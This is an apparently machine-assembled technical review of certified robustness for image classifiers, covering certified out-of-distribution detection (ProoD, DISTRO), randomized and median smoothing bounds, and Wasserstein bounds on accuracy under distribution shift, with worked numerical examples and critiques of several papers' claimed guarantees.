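| ProoD's discriminator alone | – | 72.6% | 66.4% | 65.6% |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 98.3% | 54.1% | 53.3% |

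ProoD matches ordinary networks in accuracy and in detecting unaltered out-of-distribution images, but its guaranteed AUROC of 53.3% is only slightly better than chance. Its true worst-case AUROC is at most 54.1%, so a better proof could raise the guarantee by less than one point, and any larger gain would require a better discriminator. GOOD80's worst-case AUROC lies between 43.4% and 76.8%, so it may be more robust than ProoD on these images, though nobody has proved it.

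The low figures for ACET and ATOM show why a guarantee is useful. Using stronger attacks, Meinke and colleagues found both much less robust than their developers had reported. Training on outliers tends to make a network's output constant around them, so the gradient is exactly zero and gives an ordinary attack no direction to follow. The stronger attacks started from several points, including a reduced-contrast version of each image, and added a gradient-free search.

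Guarantees also weaken as the task gets harder. ProoD's guaranteed AUROC was 19.7% on house numbers when the known classes were those of CIFAR-100, and 67.4% on photographs of aircraft when they were nine groups of ImageNet animals. Meinke and colleagues report that no current method, including their own, can prove a useful bound under attack on FPR95, the measure closest to what an operator experiences.

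### Low confidence far from the data

ProoD also removes the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues proved for inputs scaled up without limit. The discriminator's last layer computes $g$ from hidden units, and training forces all the weights in that layer to be negative. As an input $x$ is multiplied by a growing factor $\beta$, the network eventually stays in one linear region, where the hidden units equal $\beta\,Ux + d$ for a fixed matrix $U$ and vector $d$. ReLU units cannot be negative, so no entry of $Ux$ can be negative. If at least one entry is positive, that unit grows without limit, its negative weight drives $g$ towards $-\infty$, and $P(\text{ID}\mid x)$ tends to 0. The confidence then tends to $1/K$, regardless of the large classifier's output.

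With a single hidden unit $h=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $g = 4 - 0.5h$, the discriminator gives $x=1$ a 97% probability of being in-distribution. At $x=20$ that probability is 0.25%, and with ten classes the confidence is at most 10.2%.

The argument fails if $Ux=0$, for instance when every hidden unit is inactive along the ray. Meinke and colleagues found no such case in their checks, and the negative weights did not measurably harm accuracy or detection. The guarantee matters less for images, whose pixel values are bounded, than for unbounded measurements.

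### DISTRO: a denoiser in front of the classifier

*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) introduces DISTRO, which keeps both of ProoD's networks and places a one-step diffusion denoiser in front of the large classifier. With 10,000 noisy copies at $\sigma=0.12$, the denoiser raised the share of CIFAR-10 test images with a correct label and any positive certified radius from 33.9% to 82.8%.

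For detection, they report averages over several OOD sets. The last two columns come from a second comparison, in which they retrained every method using a ResNet-18 and the same 50,000 outliers.

| AUROC on CIFAR-10 | ProoD | DISTRO | ProoD, retrained | DISTRO, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.72% | 98.72% | 96.91% | 96.80% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 64.22% | 83.24% | 64.61% | 71.70% |
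| Guaranteed, ℓ∞ | 59.56% | 59.53% | 63.44% | 59.86% |
| Reported as guaranteed, ℓ2 | 52.36% | 88.97% | 44.95% | 86.63% |

Retraining cut the gain in adversarial AUROC from 19 points to 7. On CIFAR-100, the gain fell from 19 points to less than 3. ProoD's classifier was a ResNet-18 in both comparisons, so a change of architecture cannot explain the difference, but the new training data may. The gain in the ℓ2 figure, however, grew from 37 points to 42.

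The denoiser could do little to improve the ℓ∞ guarantee. ProoD's upper bound on the confidence for an OOD image assumes a classifier confidence of 1, so it depends only on the discriminator, which DISTRO leaves unchanged. The guaranteed AUROC can therefore change only through the scores of ID images. It fell from 63.44% to 59.86%, which suggests that denoising lowered the confidence on some ID images.

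The worst-case AUROC lies between the guaranteed and adversarial values, so a high adversarial AUROC is also weak evidence of robustness. After retraining, ProoD's worst-case ℓ∞ AUROC is between 63.4% and 64.6% and DISTRO's is between 59.9% and 71.7%, so DISTRO could be the less robust of the two. Franco and colleagues themselves observe that diffusion adds randomness to the gradients and makes standard attacks much less effective. This would raise the adversarial AUROC without making the detector more robust.

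In one entry of their retrained results, ATOM has a guaranteed ℓ∞ AUROC of 97.63% but an adversarial AUROC of 62.79% at the same perturbation limit. An attack cannot push a detector's AUROC below a valid guarantee, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

### Is the ℓ2 figure a lower bound?

Franco and colleagues base their ℓ2 guarantee on a theorem about the smoothed classifier, whose probabilities are averages over noisy copies. If its largest class probability is $p > 1/2$, then for every perturbation shorter than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ that probability is at most

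$$p + \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

The theorem is correct, but it proves little. The ceiling is 0.80 at $p=0.6$ and passes 1 at a $p$ of about 0.66, beyond which it excludes nothing, because probabilities cannot exceed 1. The radius also differs between images. At $\sigma=0.12$ it is 0.030 for $p=0.6$ and 0.003 for $p=0.51$, so an AUROC built from these ceilings does not correspond to a single attack size.

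Franco and colleagues create a larger problem when they turn the ceilings into an AUROC. A lower bound requires comparing the ceiling of each OOD image with the actual score of each ID image, but they use the ceiling for both. Since the ceiling rises steadily with $p$, ranking images by it is the same as ranking them by $p$, so the attack has no effect on the AUROC.

Suppose an ID image has $p=0.8$ and an OOD image has $p=0.7$. Their ceilings are 1.47 and 1.12, so the pair counts as a success. The theorem covers perturbations of the OOD image up to length 0.063, but smoothing alone cannot rule out that a perturbation of length 0.038 raises its $p$ to 0.8.

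Images with $p\le 1/2$ receive a score of 0 on the grounds that Lipschitz continuity does not hold for them, but the proof by Salman and colleagues shows that it holds for every $p$. An OOD image with $p=0.45$ at $\sigma=0.12$ could reach 0.65 under a perturbation of length 0.06, so scoring it 0 wrongly assumes that no attack can raise it.

The reported 88.97% therefore measures how well the smoothed confidence separates unattacked images when all values up to one half count as equal, and is not a true lower bound on the worst-case AUROC. DISTRO's large gain on this measure still suggests that the classifier's confidence remains useful on noisy copies once a denoiser has cleaned them.

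### A tighter bound and a valid AUROC

The Lipschitz form of smoothing, already used to certify class labels, gives a better ceiling with no condition on $p$:

$$p(x+\delta) \le \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \frac{r}{\sigma}\right) \quad\text{for } \|\delta\|_2 \le r.$$

The bound holds for each class, and therefore for the largest class probability. It can never exceed 1. The bound behind DISTRO's theorem uses a straight line with slope $\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma$, about $0.80/\sigma$. That is twice the steepest slope a smoothed probability can have, and the true limit flattens further as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. For a perturbation of half the noise level, the two ceilings are:

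| Smoothed confidence $p$ | Straight-line ceiling | Tighter ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 0.90 | 1.30 | 0.96 |

If the detector accepts inputs with a smoothed confidence of at least $\tau$, solving for $r$ gives the radius within which an OOD input stays flagged:

$$r = \sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(\tau) - \Phi^{-1}(p)\big).$$

With $p=0.3$, $\sigma=0.12$ and $\tau=0.9$, the radius is $0.12\times(1.282+0.524)=0.217$. The straight-line bound gives 0.090 for the same input. On a CIFAR-10 image, a perturbation of length 0.217 can change every pixel value by about 1/255.

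More noise-free evidence could not extend the radius much. With ten classes, the largest average probability is never below 0.1, so at this threshold no OOD input can have a radius above $2.56\sigma$, or 0.31. ProoD's ℓ∞ limit of 0.01 corresponds to an ℓ2 length of up to 0.55, which exceeds the largest radius possible at this noise level.

The same bound gives a valid guaranteed AUROC for any single radius $r$. Each image gets the transformed score $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, which a perturbation of length $r$ can change by at most $r$. If the attacker alters only OOD images, a pair of one ID and one OOD image is safe when the ID image's score is higher by more than $r$. If the attacker alters both, the difference must be more than $2r$. The guaranteed AUROC is the share of safe pairs. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) uses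 this $2r$ rule for networks whose score never changes by more than the input does, and computes the guarantee from the scores alone.

Suppose two ID images have $p=0.95$ and $0.80$, two OOD images have $p=0.60$ and $0.30$, and $\sigma=0.12$. The transformed scores are 0.197 and 0.101 for the ID images, and 0.030 and −0.063 for the OOD images. The smallest lead of an ID image over an OOD image is 0.071, so at $r=0.06$ all four pairs are safe if only OOD images can change. If both can change, the required lead is 0.12, so the pair with the smallest lead fails and the guarantee is 75%.

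### Allowing for sampling error

The detector estimates $p$ from a finite number of noisy copies, so the certificate for an OOD input needs an upper confidence limit on $p$. The lower limit, which is correct when certifying a class label, would make the radius too large.

The Clopper–Pearson method applies to counts of votes, so it cannot be used directly on averages of probabilities. Hoeffding's inequality can, and it adds a margin of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)/(2n)}$ for $n$ copies and failure probability $\alpha$. With 10,000 copies and $\alpha=0.001$, the margin is 0.019, which raises an observed average of 0.300 to an upper bound of 0.319 and reduces the radius in the example from 0.217 to 0.210. With 100 copies, the margin is 0.186 and the radius is 0.158.

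### Median smoothing for scores without limits

Averaging works for confidence because confidence lies between 0 and 1. An energy or Mahalanobis score has no fixed range, so a few extreme noisy copies could shift its average by any amount, and the bound above does not apply. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) solved this problem for bounding-box coordinates in object detection by replacing the average with the median.

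For any value $v$, the share of noisy copies that score below $v$ is the average of a function that is 0 or 1. The Lipschitz bound therefore limits how much a perturbation can change that share, and hence how far the median can move. For a perturbation of length at most $r$, the new median lies between two percentiles of the original noisy scores, at the levels

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi\!\left(\frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

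With $\sigma=0.12$ and $r=0.06$, the bounds on the median score are the 31st and 69th percentiles. Suppose an unfamiliar image has a median energy score of 6.0, and these percentiles are 5.2 and 6.9. If the detector accepts only scores of 7.5 or more, no perturbation of length up to 0.06 can get the image accepted. The bounds are tighter when the scores vary less under noise, so Chiang and colleagues place a denoiser in front of the network.

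Estimating a percentile also requires a safety margin. With 1,000 noisy copies and a failure probability of 0.001, about the 737th lowest score is a safe upper limit for the 69th percentile. With 25 copies, only the highest score is safe.

ROSS, Stoica and colleagues' defence, scores 25 noisy copies of the input, takes the median score, and adds a stability bonus when that median is high enough. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, its decision depends only on the median, but at stricter thresholds the bonus also affects the decision. In principle, the same copies could certify the decision of a detector that used the exact median over the noise. But 25 copies can certify a radius of at most $0.70\sigma$, which is 0.07 at ROSS's noise level of 0.1. The attacks in its main tests could move a CIFAR-10 image an $\ell_2$ distance of up to 1.74.

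### One radius for an accepted and classified input

When an ID input is attacked, the detector must still accept it and the classifier must still give it the same label. Both certificates hold within the smaller of their two radii, and each can use half the allowed failure probability, as in the system that chooses a noise level for each picture. An OOD input that the detector flags needs only a certified radius for rejection, since nobody uses its label.

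The detector's radius is often smaller than the label's. If the smoothed confidence $p$ is both the detection score and the class probability, the radius is $\sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\Phi^{-1}(\tau)\big)$ for acceptance and at least $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ for the label. With $p=0.97$, $\tau=0.9$ and $\sigma=0.12$, these are 0.072 and 0.226, so quoting only the label's radius would overstate the protection about threefold.

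Both radii must use the same norm and cover the same input. ProoD's ℓ∞ certificate limits confidence on OOD inputs but does not guarantee that the system will keep accepting a slightly altered ID input. Combining it with a smoothing certificate for the label therefore does not rule out an attack that makes the detector reject a real stop sign.

### Certified detectors since 2024

*Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024), a survey of the links between unfamiliar and adversarial inputs, found limited research on provable guarantees for OOD detection and no standard robustness test comparable to OpenOOD. Much of the work since then provides guarantees for related tasks instead.

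*Gradient-Regularized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) derives a radius by dividing the detection score's distance to the threshold by its Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the score can change. It also trains the network with a penalty that keeps the score's gradients small. In a ReLU network, the gradient at an input gives the exact rate of change only within that input's linear region, so a small gradient there does not guarantee a small one in the next region. The penalty can make a network easier to certify, but a certificate still needs a bound on the rate of change that holds throughout the ball around the input.

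*Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) applies smoothing to a detector of faulty products. Because each certified radius depends on the chosen threshold, the paper also proposes a certified AUROC that combines certified error rates at many thresholds. The method's main limitation is that strong noise can hide defects. The same problem affects near-OOD images, which may differ from a known class only in fine detail.

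*Fortifying Time Series* (2026) also uses median smoothing, to certify anomaly scores for sequences such as sensor readings. The method adds noise, removes most of it with a denoiser and bounds percentiles of the score. The certified radius is in dynamic-time-warping distance, which compares two sequences after stretching or compressing them in time, so a signal that arrives slightly late counts as a small change.

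*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) certifies the detection of altered inputs. It uses the margin $q$, which measures how clearly the predicted class outscores the others. If an attacker changes a clean input $x$ by $\delta$ and flips its predicted label, the altered input's margin is at most $cL\|\delta\| - q(x)$, where $L$ is the network's Lipschitz constant and $c$ is a fixed factor. For example, if $cL=2$, the clean margin is 1.5 and the change has length 1, the altered input's margin is at most 0.5, so a detector that flags margins of 0.5 or less will catch it. This detector would still accept an unaltered image of an aeroplane that a cat–dog classifier confidently classifies as a cat, because the image's margin is large.

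Networks with a built-in Lipschitz limit, such as LipNeXt, need neither sampling nor estimated constants. The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) describes them as requiring the least computation of any known way to get a guarantee, since one forward pass is enough. A detection score with such a limit would yield a radius for every input and a guaranteed AUROC for every perturbation size from the same pass. The score would still have to separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones by a wide margin, which the ProoD results suggest is harder than the proof.

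## Bounding accuracy on a shifted population

To bound how much a classifier's average accuracy could fall after a change of camera or lighting, an operator needs a measure of how far the new population of pictures is from the old one. Certificates for single inputs don't provide this bound.

### The cost of moving one population onto another

The Wasserstein distance between two populations is the least average cost of turning one into the other. A transport plan $\gamma$ pairs old pictures with new ones, and each pair costs the distance $d$ between its members:

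$$W(D,\tilde D) = \min_{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{\gamma}\big[d\big((x_1,y_1),(x_2,y_2)\big)\big].$$

Suppose the old population consists of two pictures with brightness 0.2 and 0.6, and the new one consists of two with brightness 0.3 and 0.8. Pairing them in order gives brightness differences of 0.1 and 0.2, which average 0.15. The crossed pairing averages 0.45. The distance between the populations is the smaller average, 0.15.

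*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) bounds accuracy in terms of this distance. It sets the cost to infinity when the two labels differ, so a plan may darken a picture of a cat but may not turn it into a picture of a dog. Since only the average cost is limited, some pictures may change a great deal and others not at all.

### From one input to an average

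The robust classifier adds noise $\varepsilon$ to each input once and returns the prediction of the base classifier $f$. Its smoothed accuracy on an image $x$ with label $y$ is the probability that this prediction is correct, $\bar h(x,y) = P[f(x+\varepsilon)=y]$.

The proof first compares two pictures with the same label. Their noisy copies form two overlapping clouds, and $\bar h$ can differ between them by no more than the share of each cloud that lies outside the overlap, known as the total variation distance. For Gaussian noise and pictures an ℓ2 distance $t$ apart, the two bell curves cross halfway between the centres, which gives

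$$|\bar h(x_1,y)-\bar h(x_2,y)| \le \psi(t) = 2\Phi\!\left(\frac{t}{2\sigma}\right)-1.$$

The second step is to average this inequality over the best transport plan. The curve $\psi$ is concave, meaning it flattens as $t$ grows, so the average of $\psi(t)$ is at most $\psi$ of the average $t$ (Jensen's inequality). Therefore, if the Wasserstein distance is at most $w$, average accuracy changes by at most $\psi(w)$.

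With a smoothed accuracy of 0.90, $\sigma=0.5$ and an average shift of 0.25, accuracy can fall by at most $2\Phi(0.25)-1 = 0.197$, which leaves at least 0.70. If half the images move by 0.5 and the rest stay fixed, the average shift is still 0.25, but averaging $\psi$ over the individual shifts gives a slightly smaller maximum drop of 0.191.

An attacker can still do more damage by dividing the budget unevenly between pictures. Suppose every picture has a smoothed accuracy of 0.90. By the Lipschitz form of the smoothing theorem, moving every picture by 0.25 can lower average accuracy to 0.78 at worst, while moving only a quarter of them by 1.0 can lower it to 0.73. Both values are above the bound of 0.70, which must hold however accuracy varies between pictures.

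The guarantee covers the answer from a single noisy copy, not the majority vote that Cohen and colleagues certify. If the classifier labeled 51% of the noisy copies of every picture correctly, every majority vote would be right. A shift of little more than 0.0125 at $\sigma=0.5$ could then make every vote wrong while barely changing the smoothed accuracy from 51%.

Using one copy keeps the computation small. Kumar and colleagues certified a whole population from 100,000 samples in about 25 seconds, with a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the original accuracy at 99.9% confidence. CIFAR-10 has only 60,000 pictures, so the samples must include repeats, although the bound assumes independent draws. With 10,000 independent pictures, a measured accuracy of 0.90 supports a lower bound of about 0.89, which lowers the guarantee in the example from 0.70 to 0.69.

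The inequality can also bound accuracy on clean pictures from accuracy on altered ones. Someone may "poison" a released dataset with small changes so that models trained on it do well on similarly altered pictures but fail on clean ones. If no change is longer than 0.2 and $\sigma=0.4$, a noisy classifier's accuracy on clean pictures can't be more than 19.7 points below its accuracy on the poisoned ones. The noise itself lowered accuracy a lot in that experiment.

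### Colour, hue and brightness

A faint colour cast over a whole picture is a large ℓ2 change, so Kumar and colleagues measure such shifts by the transformation's settings instead of by pixel changes. Their colour shift multiplies the red, green and blue channels by $2^{\theta_R}$, $2^{\theta_G}$ and $2^{\theta_B}$, then rescales the picture so that its brightest value is 1. The distance between two versions is the length of the vector $\theta = (\theta_R, \theta_G, \theta_B)$, so doubling red alone is a shift of 1. Applying two colour shifts in a row is the same as applying one with their settings added, so adding noise to $\theta$ gives the same kind of guarantee as adding noise to pixels.

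The experiments used a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10. In one colour experiment with a smoothing noise of 10, an average shift of 1 can lower accuracy by at most 4 points. The brightness and saturation experiments drew each setting uniformly between 0 and $a$, so an average shift of $w$ can lower accuracy by at most $w/a$, or 8.3 points when $a=12$ and $w=1$. The certified accuracy was often higher than the measured accuracy of an undefended network under random shifts.

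Two of the guarantees are the same for a shift of any size. If the hue of every picture is rotated by a random angle, two pictures that differ only by a hue rotation have the same distribution of noisy copies, so $\psi$ is zero. Certified accuracy was 87.9% for any hue shift. For colour shifts, keeping one randomly chosen channel, rescaling it to a maximum of 1 and setting the others to zero gave 87.1%. The drawback is that the classifier can no longer use the relations between colours, and its accuracy on unshifted pictures stays several points below that of ordinary CIFAR-10 networks.

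Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Robustness against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization*, found similar trends on images of house numbers. All these guarantees hold only for shifts that follow the stated formula. For example, a lamp that tints one side of a scene produces an image at infinite distance from the original, because the tint is not a colour shift of this kind.

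### Rotations and blur

The same idea gives certificates for single pictures. If a classifier labels 90% of randomly rotated copies "cat" and the random angles have a standard deviation of 20°, the smoothing theorem would certify the label for rotations of up to $20\times1.28 = 25.6°$. This assumes that two successive rotations are equivalent to one rotation by the sum of their angles. On a pixel grid, each rotation also blurs the picture slightly, so a valid certificate has to allow for the resulting error.

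*GSmooth* (2022) extends smoothing to transformations such as rotational and zoomed blur. Accuracy under an adaptive attack was always higher than certified accuracy, which the paper presents as evidence that the certificates are tight. This would be true of any valid certificate, even a loose one, and tightness would also require the two accuracies to be close.

For corruptions that have no formula, *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) learns a compact code for how images change and adds the smoothing noise to that code. At $\sigma=0.84$, accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images was 92.5%, about 2 points above the best adversarially trained network. At $\sigma=3.19$, the method could in theory certify a radius of 10.2, but the noise had a typical length of 23, so the network had to classify images with corruptions far stronger than most in the data. The certificate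 also covers only corruptions that the learned code can produce.

### Training against the worst nearby population

Distributionally robust training tries to lower the loss on the worst population within a set distance. Searching over populations directly is intractable, so Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2018) put a price $\gamma$ on altering each picture. If the average squared ℓ2 change is at most $\rho$, the average loss is at most

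$$\gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_{x_0}\Big[\max_x\big\{\ell(x)-\gamma\|x-x_0\|_2^2\big\}\Big].$$

Training repeatedly finds the altered picture that maximises the bracket and lowers the loss on it. Suppose the loss is 0.3 at the original picture and rises by 2 per unit of distance, and $\gamma=4$. The bracket is largest for an alteration of length 0.25, which raises the loss by 0.5 and incurs a penalty of $4\times0.25^2=0.25$, so the bracket equals $0.3+0.5-0.25=0.55$. For $\rho=0.25^2$, the bound is $0.25+0.55=0.80$, which equals the loss after a shift of 0.25.

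The inner search is reliable only when the penalty for moving an input outweighs the curvature of the loss. This restricts the guarantee to small shifts and rules out ReLU units, whose slope jumps at zero. *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers* (Yang, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) averages the loss over Gaussian noise, which makes it smooth for any network. On CIFAR-10, under an attack of length 0.92, this method had an accuracy of 66.9%, compared with 48.7% for SmoothAdv. These figures measure accuracy against one attack and are not certified. On MNIST, the two methods had similar certified accuracy. Ordinary adversarial training reached only 0.9% in the CIFAR-10 test, compared with 23.0% for a network trained with random noise, so the baselines may not have been tuned well.

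The certificate also counts the noise as part of the shift. At $\sigma=0.1$, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has an $\ell_2$ norm of about 5.5, and the formula for matching attack sizes includes it. The listed size of 0.92 must therefore exclude the noise, so it can't be the certificate's radius.

Both methods bound the loss, so they give less information about accuracy than Kumar and colleagues' theorem does. A classifier can be wrong only if it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so each error has a cross-entropy loss of at least 0.69. The error rate is therefore at most the average loss divided by 0.69. A bound of 0.14 on the loss limits errors to about 20%, but the bound of 0.80 in the example is too large to limit them at all. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) examines this mismatch between the loss used in training and the error that matters.

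### Straight and curved bounds

Many earlier bounds multiply the average shift by a Lipschitz constant, the most that the loss can change per unit of distance. Kumar and colleagues object that this constant can grow rapidly for deep networks. Smoothing gives a small constant, because smoothed accuracy changes by at most $0.40/\sigma$ per unit of distance. At $\sigma=0.5$, multiplying this constant by a shift of 0.25 limits the fall in accuracy to 0.199, close to the limit of 0.197 from the curve. For a shift of 1, the limit is 0.80, compared with 0.68 from the curve.

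Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, builds such curves for losses that have no Lipschitz constant. The method finds the largest rise in loss for any sample image within each distance, draws the lowest concave curve above those values, and reads the bound off at the average shift. Chu notes that the common alternative, multiplying the shift by the average gradient, only approximates the rise for tiny shifts and is not a true upper bound. But a curve based on the worst image can be very pessimistic. If the loss simply counts errors and one correctly labelled image lies 0.05 from the decision boundary, the curve reaches 1 at a shift of 0.05, so the bound is uninformative for larger shifts.

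### Certified radii on corrupted pictures

Weather effects are harder to bound than a colour cast. Haze that changes every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 has an ℓ2 length of 5.5. At $\sigma=0.5$, Kumar and colleagues' bound allows accuracy to fall to zero, and guaranteeing a loss of at most 20 percentage points would require $\sigma=11$. Evidence about accuracy under such shifts comes instead from measuring it on shifted images.

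*Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (Sun, Mehra and colleagues, 2021) certified corrupted test images one at a time. The smoothing theorem holds around any input, so these certificates are as valid as those for clean images, but their radii are smaller. The table gives average certified radii, counting misclassified images as zero. Low-frequency corruptions, such as fog, frost, snow, brightness and contrast, change an image gradually across its whole area.

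| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-10, low-frequency | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, corrupted | ImageNet, low-frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | 0.461 | 0.363 | 0.301 | 0.600 | 0.256 | 0.155 |
| With consistency penalty | 0.535 | 0.439 | 0.346 | 0.736 | 0.395 | 0.220 |
| FourierMix and a two-level penalty | 0.535 | 0.460 | 0.384 | 0.750 | 0.397 | 0.239 |

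On ImageNet, the average radius fell by 57% over all corruptions and by 74% on the low-frequency ones. Sun and colleagues attribute the larger drop at low frequencies to the training noise. Natural pictures have most of their power in low frequencies, whereas Gaussian noise is equally strong at all of them, so training on it mainly prepares a network for high-frequency disturbances. They checked this by adding single wave patterns of length 4 to CIFAR-10 pictures. Average radii stayed below 0.3 for low and middle frequencies and were large for high ones. SmoothAdv and MACER had the same weakness.

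Their remedy, FourierMix, randomly changes the strength and position of every frequency in the training pictures and penalises the classifier when its predictions differ between the altered versions. Jeong and Shin's consistency penalty accounts for most of the improvement over Gaussian augmentation, and for nearly all of it on ImageNet. FourierMix contributes more on low-frequency CIFAR-10 corruptions, where it accounts for almost half of the gain.

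The average certified radius can fall because the classifier makes more errors or because the radii of correctly labelled pictures shrink. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) reports both average radius and accuracy, so the two effects can be separated. From the mildest to the most severe corruptions of CIFAR-10, the average radius under Gaussian augmentation fell from 0.392 to 0.298 and accuracy fell from 68.6% to 59.6%. Dividing the average radius by accuracy gives the average radius of correctly labelled pictures, which fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Roughly half of the decline in the overall average therefore came from new errors and the rest from smaller radii.

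*Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness* (2024) describes the same two routes for images from a new domain and attributes them to features that happened to accompany a class in training, such as the colour of a digit. Hedayatnia and colleagues found that a diffusion denoiser introduces its own covariate shift, so it is not an obvious fix.

### New classes and new proportions

Kumar and colleagues' bound excludes new classes because it sets an infinite transport cost between examples with different labels. If even one picture in a thousand in the new population shows an aeroplane, every transport plan from a cat–dog population must match some cats or dogs to aeroplanes, so the distance is infinite. Changing the cost function wouldn't improve accuracy on these pictures, because the classifier can't answer "aeroplane". If a share $s$ of the new population belongs to unknown classes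 and the rest lies within $w$ of the old population, accuracy in the running example is at least $(1-s)(0.90-\psi(w))$. Using this bound requires an upper limit on $s$, and finding inputs from unknown classes takes a semantic-shift detector, which makes errors of its own.

Because relabelling has infinite cost, the bound also doesn't cover changes in the proportions of known classes. For example, turning a population of 50% cats into one of 60% cats requires relabelling some pictures. If the new proportions are known, an operator can handle such a change by certifying each class separately and weighting the results by those proportions.

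Measuring the distance between two populations without their labels can make an accuracy bound false. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) states a Lipschitz bound for any covariate shift of limited size, with the distance measured on inputs alone. A classifier that always answers "cat" has a Lipschitz constant of zero, so the bound implies that its error can never change under such a shift. But if the share of dogs rises from 50% to 90%, its error rises from 50% to 90% too, and this is still a covariate shift because every picture keeps its correct label. The proof wrongly assumes that two inputs have the same distribution of labels when it compares their losses.

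### Estimating the size of a real shift

All these guarantees take the size of the shift as given. Kumar and colleagues (2023) obtain it either by constructing the shift themselves or by measuring the change in a sample of matched pairs and adding a margin for sampling error. An example of a constructed shift is adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the three colour settings, which moves pictures by 0.80 on average.

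Suppose 1,000 pairs of photographs show the same scenes before and after a change, with an average distance of 0.25 and no possible distance above 1. At 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality adds 0.048 to the average distance, which lowers the guaranteed accuracy from 0.70 to 0.67 when $\sigma=0.5$.

Real shifts rarely come with original and shifted versions of the same input. A new hospital's scans, for example, show different patients, so an analyst has to estimate the distance between the two populations from unrelated samples. According to Chu, the distance needed to cover sampling error shrinks only like $N^{-1/n}$ for $N$ samples in $n$ dimensions. Halving it takes 8 times as many samples in three dimensions and $2^{3072}$ times as many for the pixel values of CIFAR-10. At any practical sample size, even two sets of images from the same population would therefore look far apart. Features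 or colour settings have fewer dimensions, but a distance measured on them misses any change they don't capture.

Unlabelled pictures also can't show whether the correct labels have changed for the same kind of input, as Gokavarapu and colleagues point out. Labelled pictures can, but they make the bound largely unnecessary. If a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 randomly chosen new pictures right, its accuracy on that population is at least about 0.87 with 99.9% confidence, far above the 0.70 from the Wasserstein bound. The bound is more useful before any such pictures exist, when an engineer can limit the shift, for example by specifying how far a camera's colour balance may drift.
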